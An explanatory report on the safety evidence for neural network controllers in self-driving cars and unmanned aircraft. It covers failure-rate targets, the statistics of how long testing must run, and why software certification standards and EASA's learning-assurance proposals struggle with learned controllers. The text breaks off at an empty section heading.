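# Neural network controllers in self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft: the gap in safety evidence and the case for external guards

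## How neural networks steer cars and fly drones

A neural network controller is a trained network whose output directly sets or selects a vehicle's motion, such as a steering angle, a path for the next few seconds, or the power to each motor of a drone. Such controllers already drive cars on public roads and beat human champions at drone racing. They learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules, so it is hard to predict how one will act in a situation its makers never tried, and a single bad output can kill. The central safety question is what would justify trusting one with lives.

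### One turn of the loop

Autoware, a publicly documented, open-source software package for self-driving vehicles, is one example of how software drives a car. In the conventional design described in its *Architecture 1.0*, cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) measure the surroundings. Localization software estimates the car's position and speed, and perception software identifies other vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights. Planning software then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed attached to each point. Finally, control software, described in Autoware's *Control component design*, converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration and sends them to the car. The car's movement changes what the cameras record, and the cycle repeats.

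Under the default settings in Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*, the controller sends a new command every 0.03 seconds, while the steering has a delay of 0.24 seconds. The controller therefore sends about eight commands before the first one affects the wheels.

A loop like this can absorb errors or amplify them. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second points one degree away from the direction of its lane. It drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres per second, and after three seconds it is about a metre off centre. If the controller steers back, the car returns to the centre. But if the network trained only on views from the middle of the lane, the camera image is now unlike anything in its training data, and its next command is less reliable. Researchers call this compounding error, because that command takes the car even further from the views in its training data.

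Compounding error also means that engineers can't judge a controller by testing it on recorded images one at a time. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about mathematical proofs for aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. A proof about how a network's outputs depend on its inputs doesn't cover how each output affects the next input, so the analysis also needs a model of the vehicle's motion.

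### Learning from an expert, learning from a score

A deep network is a long formula arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results on. The first list might hold the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last a steering angle. Training adjusts the weights (also called parameters) in many small steps to reduce a measure of error.

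In imitation learning, that measure is the distance between the network's output and what an expert did in the same situation. Engineers record people driving and train the network to reproduce the recorded actions. The simplest version is called behavioural cloning, and its usual weakness is compounding error.

If a cloned driver has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each step of a drive H steps long, and never recovers from a mistake, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere is at most εH. Each failure can spoil up to H steps, so the expected number of bad steps can grow like εH². Doubling the length of the drive can therefore quadruple the expected number of bad steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a proof that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation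 Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a worse result for continuous actions, such as steering angles. In some problems that look harmless, the learned driver's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with H.

These are worst cases, and real roads are often easier. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small network of 1.36 million parameters trained to imitate about 3.3 hours of demonstrations in a driving simulator. The network then drove for hours without help, including on routes it had not been trained on, though with no other traffic on the road.

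The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. Engineers let the trained network act, ask the expert what the right action would have been in the situations the network reached, add those answers to the data and train the network again.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator where crashes do no damage, and training makes the actions that raise a numerical score, called the reward, more likely. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a racing drone with a reward that included a term for progress along the track, a bonus for passing through a gate and a penalty for spinning too fast. A network trained this way practises recovering from its own mistakes, but its behaviour depends on how faithful the simulator is and whether the reward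 reflects what the engineers wanted.

Most self-driving projects combine the two methods. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), developers usually start by training the network to imitate logged human driving, using on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours at production scale. They then fine-tune it, sometimes by reinforcement learning in a simulator that generates the camera images.

### Where the network sits

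Engineers can confine a network to perception and leave the driving decisions to conventional software. The default version of Autoware follows hand-written rules but uses learned models to detect objects in lidar data, as Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* notes. Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty*, mention similar designs for some racing drones, which extract a simple description of the surroundings and pass it to classical planning and control software. In all these systems, the planning and control software still depends on the perception network's output.

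A network can also replace one decision rule while the surrounding software stays the same. Autoware users can replace the rule-based planner with the learned Diffusion Planner, which takes in the car's position, the map, the route, nearby objects and the traffic lights, and produces candidate trajectories. Woven by Toyota built a similar planner from a single network and added a thin layer of rules, for instance to make sure the car stops far enough from a red light. The best-known aircraft example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) replaced the system's huge table of scores with networks.

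In end-to-end driving, one trained model, or a chain of models trained together, turns sensor data into a driving plan or command. Many such car models output a trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows. Drone models can also control the motors directly. SkyDreamer sends commands to a drone's four motors with no stabilising controller in between, and has flown at up to 21 metres per second. The term "end-to-end" still needs qualifying here, because a separate network first reduces the camera image to a black-and-white mask of the gates.

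End-to-end training is attractive because every part of the system adapts to the final goal, whereas in a conventional pipeline errors accumulate as modules pass their outputs to one another. But engineers can inspect those intermediate outputs. A single large network has no explicit list of detected pedestrians or traffic lights to check, which Autoware's developers cite as one reason such networks are hard to debug and validate.

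### From ALVINN to a driving model trained in a day

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had about 36,600 weights and took as input a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser range image. After half an hour of training on 1,200 artificial road images, it drove the van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second, slower than a walk. A hand-written program from the same university, running on a more powerful computer, drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop and tune to that level.

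Pomerleau already saw that the network needed more than examples of accurate driving, because it also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road. A later version learned from a human driver in under five minutes, but a good driver rarely strays and so gives few examples of returning. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 more, as if the van had drifted, and paired each with a corrected steering direction. This version drove at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

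*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that followed. Nvidia's DAVE-2, whose network is better known as PilotNet, again turned camera images into steering commands. Later systems such as UniAD kept recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but trained them together towards a shared objective. More recent models borrow from language models and image generators, and some generate possible future scenes.

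By 2026 some groups no longer trained networks to imitate human drivers. In *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only network imitates a software driver trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released free software for self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another. It needs one graphics processor instead of the eight used by the original method.

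KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) shows most clearly how accessible all this has become. In November 2026 the research group released a camera-only driving policy with 68 million parameters, roughly 1,850 times as many as ALVINN, together with the code and the full training recipe. The policy takes the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, a few points along the intended route. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day, using a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a type of machine that cloud companies rent out by the hour. In the AlpaSim simulator it scored higher than Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours of curated private data, though about seven of KE:SAI's hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes.

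Much of the recipe is designed to keep the network from relying on shortcuts. In ordinary driving, the current speed predicts the next speed very well, so a network can do well in training by continuing at its current speed, but then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. KE:SAI therefore withheld the speed until the network had learned to interpret images, and the route points until it had learned to drive.

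At forks in the road, ALVINN's steering tended to swing back and forth between the two branches, and a network that minimises its average error may aim between them. To handle this, KE:SAI used a diffusion model, which can learn both paths and commit to one. Across six benchmarks, its policy scored about the same as the best published models trained by imitation alone. That is impressive for a day's training, but benchmark scores are weak evidence of how often the policy would crash on a public road.

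### Why engineers choose networks

The oldest reason for using neural networks is that nobody knows how to write good rules for camera images. A programmer has to decide which features matter, write a detector for each and work out how to steer from them, then start over for a different sort of road. ALVINN learned to do this through training, forming detectors for painted lines on multi-lane roads and for the road's edges on single-lane roads. Hand-written planners have similar trouble with manoeuvres that drivers negotiate among themselves, such as merging or giving way.

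A narrower reason to use a neural network is to save memory. The ACAS Xu tables for horizontal manoeuvres alone take up several gigabytes, which *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes as a challenge for typical onboard computers. A network can approximate these tables in far less space.

Learned control can also take less time to compute and make the vehicle itself faster. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites a network that needed 7 microseconds per step and could steady a drone thrown upside down at 5 metres per second. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) flew a drone with a control network of three layers of 64 units, which sent motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, and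 it reached 100 kilometres per hour on the track.

The same team trained several versions and found that the faster ones were less robust. Their most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent), a rate acceptable for a racing team but not for an airline. Most of the five failures were due to hardware or development problems.

### Who catches the mistakes

A controller's mistakes matter more when no person is there to catch them. The usual scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the person may stop driving but must take over on request. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other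 conditions in which it is meant to work). Level 5 would remove that limit.

Developers are building or planning end-to-end networks for both Level 2 and Level 4 driving. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* lists Vision Pilot, an open-source end-to-end system for Level 2, and Autoware's own roadmap leads towards end-to-end driving at Level 4. Driverless operation is well past the experimental stage, and Waymo reports its total mileage in the title of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An alert driver can brake when a Level 2 network fails to, but a Level 4 vehicle has to handle the failure itself, and one proposed way to do that is with a guard.

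A guard is a component outside the network that monitors the network or the vehicle and can block, change or replace the network's commands. It has to act while a simpler, more trusted controller or manoeuvre can still prevent an accident.

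## How reliable the controller must be, and why testing alone cannot show it

How much a neural network controller needs an external guard depends on how rarely it must fail and how much of that reliability its makers can demonstrate. Regulators and standards bodies have set numerical limits on failure rates for airliner systems, drones and car electronics, and self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. Some of the limits are so low that nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that a system meets them.

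### Four safety figures

The strictest limit applies to airliners. European guidance, which the training company Sassofia (2024) restates, caps the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition (roughly, one that would destroy the aircraft or kill most people on board) at one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The official term is "extremely improbable". Sassofia explains that this means engineers do not expect the failure to happen even once in the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

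According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from the objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each condition's share is one in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure with this probability has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

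The European Union Aviation Safety Agency assesses drone operations with a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the limit at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The aim is for drones to be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft. The limit for mid-air collisions is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

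ISO 26262, the international standard for car electronics, grades functions by how much harm a malfunction could do. At the highest grade, ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal (for example, that the car must not steer by itself) less than once per 100 million hours.

The figure for human driving is a measurement, not a target. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, gives a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the first half of the year is usually safer than the second. That figure is also uncertain, since NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the non-profit National Safety Council,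 gives 1.12 for the same six months.

| Figure | Rate | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition | Software faults, and every other failure condition |
| Drones under SORA | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Deaths of uninvolved people on the ground | Mid-air collisions, and people who agreed to take part |
| Car electronics at ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ per hour | Random hardware faults that violate a safety goal | Design faults, including all software faults |
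| US driving in 2025 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | Every road death within 30 days of a crash | Injuries that people survive |

These figures measure different things, so converting them to one unit does not make them directly comparable. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the US road figure is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly 300 times the airliner limit. But the airliner limit covers one failure condition out of perhaps a hundred, and one such failure can kill hundreds of people. The road figure counts individual deaths, including those caused by drunk drivers, worn tyres and pedestrians stepping out without looking.

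The drone limit also depends on how many people are below. A drone over empty fields can lose control far more often than one over a city and still kill fewer than one person per million hours. The ISO 26262 limit is the least relevant to a neural network because it applies only to hardware failures. If the network mistakes a lorry for open sky while its chip works correctly, the mistake would not count as one.

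US death rates also vary widely by vehicle and state. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transport research group TRIP, reports 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists in 2024 and 0.78 for people in cars. NHTSA estimates that the overall rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi. A driverless taxi that matched the national average in Massachusetts would have about twice the state's death rate.

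### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in each hour, independent of what happens in other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn).

Now suppose p is the highest acceptable rate. A controller that fails this often, or more often, could still get through the test by luck. If the testers want the chance of that to be no more than 5 per cent, they need

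e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result holds with "95 per cent confidence", which means that a controller no better than p would fail the test at least 19 times in 20. This differs from the probability that a controller that passes is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the test takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft that Littlewood and Strigini describe would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so 30 such fleets would each have to fly for 30 years without the failure occurring once.

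For driving, the required test distance is large but not absurd, and it grows as human drivers get safer. It is 250 million miles at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the 2024 rate, about 272 million at the 2025 rate, and about 294 million at the rate for early 2026.

Testing against the drone limit would take only 3 million flight hours, which 1,000 drones flying without a break would complete in about four months. They would have to fly over realistic numbers of people, though, because a crash in a desert would be unlikely to kill anyone.

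Hardware engineers usually avoid such tests by calculating a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, which mostly fail separately through wear, heat or damage. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

These figures assume that the test produces no failures. If the testers allow one failure, the condition becomes e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05, and n rises to about 4.74/p. At the 2025 rate, allowing one death lengthens the road test from 272 million miles to about 431 million, and allowing two lengthens it to about 572 million. The testers also need to decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they plan for none and extend the test only when someone dies, a controller with exactly the limiting failure rate passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

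### What a fix does to the evidence

After a failure, engineers will want to fix the controller, and the fixed version then replaces the one that had all the test hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse it can make things. They saw no way to become confident in the fixed version except to run it for a long time too.

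Retraining a network makes its reliability harder to show by testing. It can change weights throughout the network, so examples meant to improve its behaviour at roundabouts may also change what it does on motorways. Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence if engineers have good reason, independent of those miles, to think the new version is at least as safe. On the strictest view, engineers must start counting miles again after every update.

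If each bug fix makes failures rarer, engineers can fit a curve to the improvement and extend it. This technique, called reliability growth modelling, can still require an impractical amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied it to data from an earlier experiment. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, for software that handles ten inputs a second. For one program, the fitted curve reached the target after 23 bugs had been fixed. If the curve is right, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

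Testing finds the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli also calculated how long testers would have to run the software before it failed. With the same target, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The single-copy figure is longer than the 340,000 years above mainly because their target spreads the one-in-a-billion chance over ten hours instead of one. They assumed that the chance of failure is the same for every input, and noted that testers need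 even more data if it changes during a flight.

### Combining unreliable parts

Another approach is to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable programs. Three teams each write a version, and the system uses the majority's output. Butler and Finelli consider a case where each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together during an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they aren't, it could be as high as 10⁻², a million times higher. The case for the system's safety therefore depends on the failures being independent.

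Testing can't show whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, but a joint failure would probably not occur even in a 100-year test. The testers would then badly overestimate the system's safety if they assumed independence.

There is also direct evidence that programs tend to fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. An image from a camera facing a low sun is likely to be hard for every network, even if they were trained separately. Anyone who claims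 that a controller and its guard will almost never fail at the same moment faces the same problem.

### Showing that a car is safer than a person

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied these statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The best-known result in "Driving to Safety" applies the rule of three to road deaths. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

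This is a poor test for a fleet that is good but not perfect. By the same arithmetic, cars twice as safe as human drivers would still have a nearly 80 per cent chance of at least one death in that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed if deaths do happen. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

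Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. Even then, a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer would fail the test one time in five. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer fleet about 99, and the test has to be sensitive enough to detect that difference. If the improvement is only 5 per cent, the distance grows to 215 billion miles.

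Most of their assumptions make the test shorter than it should be. They treat the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also treat the fleet as a single driver that never changes, and each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people. They include motorcycle deaths in the human rate, reasoning that some motorcyclists may one day switch to driverless cars. Leaving those deaths out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

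### What large fleets can show

The estimates in years assumed a fleet of 100 cars and are now out of date. Waymo alone reports more than 200 million driverless miles, which is close to the distance cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The company's mileage is still less than a fiftieth of the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20 per cent lower death rate. The miles also span many software updates. They come from the streets where the company operates, so the right comparison is with human drivers on those streets. They are not evidence for another company's network, or for a policy that a research group trained in a day. This evidence also comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before selling its cars.

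Less severe crashes provide better statistical evidence because they are much more common. Kalra and Paddock use a human rate of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing a 20 per cent improvement on those rates takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, and the largest fleet has passed both. For a company of that size, injury and crash rates are probably the best evidence available.

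One weakness of comparing a fleet with human drivers is that the human crash record is incomplete, because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. A fleet with 250 crashes over the same distance would be about a third worse than human drivers by the reported rate, but about a third better by the estimate.

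The other weakness is that fewer minor crashes need not mean fewer deaths. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death, but that ratio may not hold for a network. A network that never scrapes a parked car but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed would have a high death rate despite having few crashes. This problem would show up only slowly in the injury and crash figures.

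### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to overcome the time limit, since 10,000 simulated aircraft, each running 100 times faster than real time, would fly 3 billion hours in about four months.

Butler and Finelli thought accelerated testing would help only with slow systems. A program that receives one input a month might need just 16 days of it, but a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They argued that the main doubt is then whether the test software can be trusted, including the test harness, which runs the simulated tests, and the test oracle, which decides whether each response was correct.

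Even a huge number of simulated miles may not make up for a small error in the simulator. Suppose the simulator draws wet roads at night slightly too clearly, and this hides a fatal mistake the real car would make once every 10 million miles. The car could then complete a trillion simulated miles without a crash and still kill people at about nine times the human rate. This is especially worrying for a network trained in the same simulator, because it may have learned to depend on the simulator's flaws.

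In scenario tests, engineers simulate thousands of variations of dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, rather than ordinary driving. This is an efficient way to find faults. But to turn the results into a crash rate, engineers have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads and include the situations nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a test predicts reliability in use only if its inputs are statistically like the real ones, and that there was no known way to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

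Simulation is good at showing that a controller is unsafe. It can also support a claim of moderate reliability if engineers have compared the simulator with real driving. To support a rate like one failure in a billion hours, they would need to show that the simulator's results are almost never misleading, and they don't have enough real-world data for that either.

### Starting from what is already known

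The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of the controller. In practice, its makers know a good deal about it from earlier versions, similar products and the way they built it. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, which can shorten the test.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a period without failures justifies. If the observer starts with no prior evidence and the system runs for some time without failing, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. In the simplest version of their model, prior evidence acts like extra hours of failure-free running. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million hours without failure, the other 999,000 must come from what they believed before the test.

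Evidence that strong is hard to find. Suppose a development method has produced a safe enough system in all n projects that used it. With no other evidence, the chance that it will do so in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system isn't safe enough. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that someone has confirmed the ten earlier successes and that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

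In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults at all than that it has a particular failure rate. This could help with a small program that has an exact specification, but it helps less with a network that reads camera images, because nobody can write down the right response to every possible image.

Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with two opposite lessons that engineers have drawn from these arguments. Some respected practitioners, they report, oppose putting probabilities on design faults at all, and regard the attempt as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others have used the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ to defend the existing practice of approving aircraft software by how its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a calculation showing only weak grounds for confidence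 was useful, because regulators and the public ought to know when those grounds are weak. They also denied having set any fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also mention the alternative of designing the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. They give the example of British nuclear guidelines, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

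## Why software certification does not fit learned controllers, and what regulators propose

Nobody can run airborne software long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators judge it mainly by how its developers worked. That only makes sense if the developers can explain why each piece of the program is there, which they can't do for the individual weights of a neural network. Regulators have started to write rules for learned software, but most of what they have published so far is not binding.

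### How airliner software wins approval

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their safety rules. It is not legally required, but nearly every manufacturer uses it.

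The amount of certification work depends on the worst harm a software failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would be minor, has to meet 26. None of these objectives sets a maximum failure rate.

Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, and reviewers check every step against the previous one.

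Testers then derive tests from the requirements, including tests with extreme and invalid inputs, and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software brakes if the speed is above 5 metres per second and the aircraft is more than 2 metres off its line. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the speed condition holds, and one where only the distance condition holds.

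If the tests don't run some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Coverage is mainly useful for catching the last case.

### One requirement, followed down to the weights

Take an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway and must stay within two metres of the centreline. In a conventional design, sensors measure the sideways offset y and the angle θ between the aircraft and the line. A low-level requirement might set the nosewheel angle to

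δ = −(k₁y + k₂θ), limited to 30 degrees either way,

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers that the engineers chose. A programmer can turn this into a few lines of code, and a reviewer can compare the two. Testers can try offsets of 0, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, a missing sensor reading, and values that reach each limit. The same formula applies everywhere between the limits, so a correct answer at 1.9 metres is good evidence about 1.8.

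If a network that converts a camera image directly into a nosewheel angle replaces the formula, the top-level requirement still applies, because anyone can measure whether the aircraft stayed within two metres. But nobody can write the low-level requirements, which would have to specify the right response to every pattern of pixels that a centreline can produce, including in rain, in glare or under tyre marks. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also found that the biggest differences from conventional software were in low-level requirements and their verification.

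Traceability also fails for the network's weights. Engineers can easily trace the short program that runs the network to a requirement such as "compute this network", but the steering behaviour is in the weights. A weight of 0.037 in the third layer has no requirement of its own, because it contributes to the response to almost every image. Engineers can trace the whole file of weights back to a training run and a dataset, but that doesn't show whether the behaviour is right.

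Review has the same limit. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplication code is correct and that the aircraft carries the right weights file, but can't tell from reading the file what the aircraft will do at a junction with faded markings.

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. A single image runs nearly every line of the program. The most common kind of unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a handful of images will exercise both outcomes. Testers could reach full coverage in an afternoon, but this would not reveal whether the network had learned to follow the edge of the grass instead of the painted line. They could instead measure coverage by combinations of active and inactive units, but 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

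Tests can still find faults in a learned controller. But a correct answer on one image is weaker evidence than it would be for conventional software that the controller will also handle a similar image with a new shadow across the line, because no simple formula connects the two.

These problems are smaller for the ACAS Xu networks because engineers can compare a network's output with the table it replaced and can sometimes formally verify that a property holds for a whole range of inputs.

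### The same problem in cars

ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard, prescribes a similar process for software. Engineers identify hazards, grade them, derive safety requirements, write the code and test it at each stage. For the highest hazard grade, the standard highly recommends the same coverage measure that DO-178C uses at Level A. This process fails for a lane-keeping network at the same steps as for the taxiing network.

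The standard also deals only with malfunctions. Low sun on a wet road could make the network follow a strip of tar instead of the lane marking even if nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for conditions, such as the sun and the tar, that could make a system with no faults behave dangerously, and then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They classify driving scenarios as dangerous or not, and as known or unknown. They redesign the system to reduce the known dangers, and use road tests and simulation to look for unknown ones. The carmaker must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and show that the system meets that limit, which raises the same difficulties as testing for rare events.

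ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance specific to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, dataset management, how data and training can introduce errors, the safety argument that ties the evidence together, and monitoring after release. A team building the lane-keeping network would have to say how much of its data shows wet roads, low sun and worn markings, and why that is enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

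None of these three standards is law in itself, though carmakers often require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262 by contract.

### EASA's plan to assure the learning

EASA has gone further than most regulators in working out what could replace the certification steps that do not work for learned controllers. In 2021, it proposed moving the focus of assurance from code to data and training, and called this "learning assurance" (Aviation Today, 2021). It said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample will perform well enough on data outside that sample.

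*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, explains how EASA changes the development process. Engineers usually draw that process as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and the learning, and the second covers the implementation of the finished network.

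For the taxiing aircraft, engineers would first define the operational design domain, which covers the airports, the light and weather, and how worn the markings may be. They would collect data representing those conditions and keep the test data separate from the training data. After training the network, they would measure its performance on the test data, then check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace a steering command to a written rule, but they can check whether it arose in conditions the designers had planned for.

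Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, includes partial trials of the guidelines with Boeing on an automatic taxiing system and with Daedalean on a camera-based landing aid. EASA warned in the same document that following the guidelines does not guarantee approval.

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information in the background. Level 1 systems assist a person who still makes the decisions. Level 2 systems can decide and act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention. A network that steers a taxiing airliner while the pilot supervises would be at Level 2, and the same network in a pilotless cargo aircraft could be at Level 3. These levels don't correspond to the SAE levels for cars. EASA separately rates the harm a failure could cause, and both ratings affect how much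 evidence it asks for.

### What EASA has formally proposed

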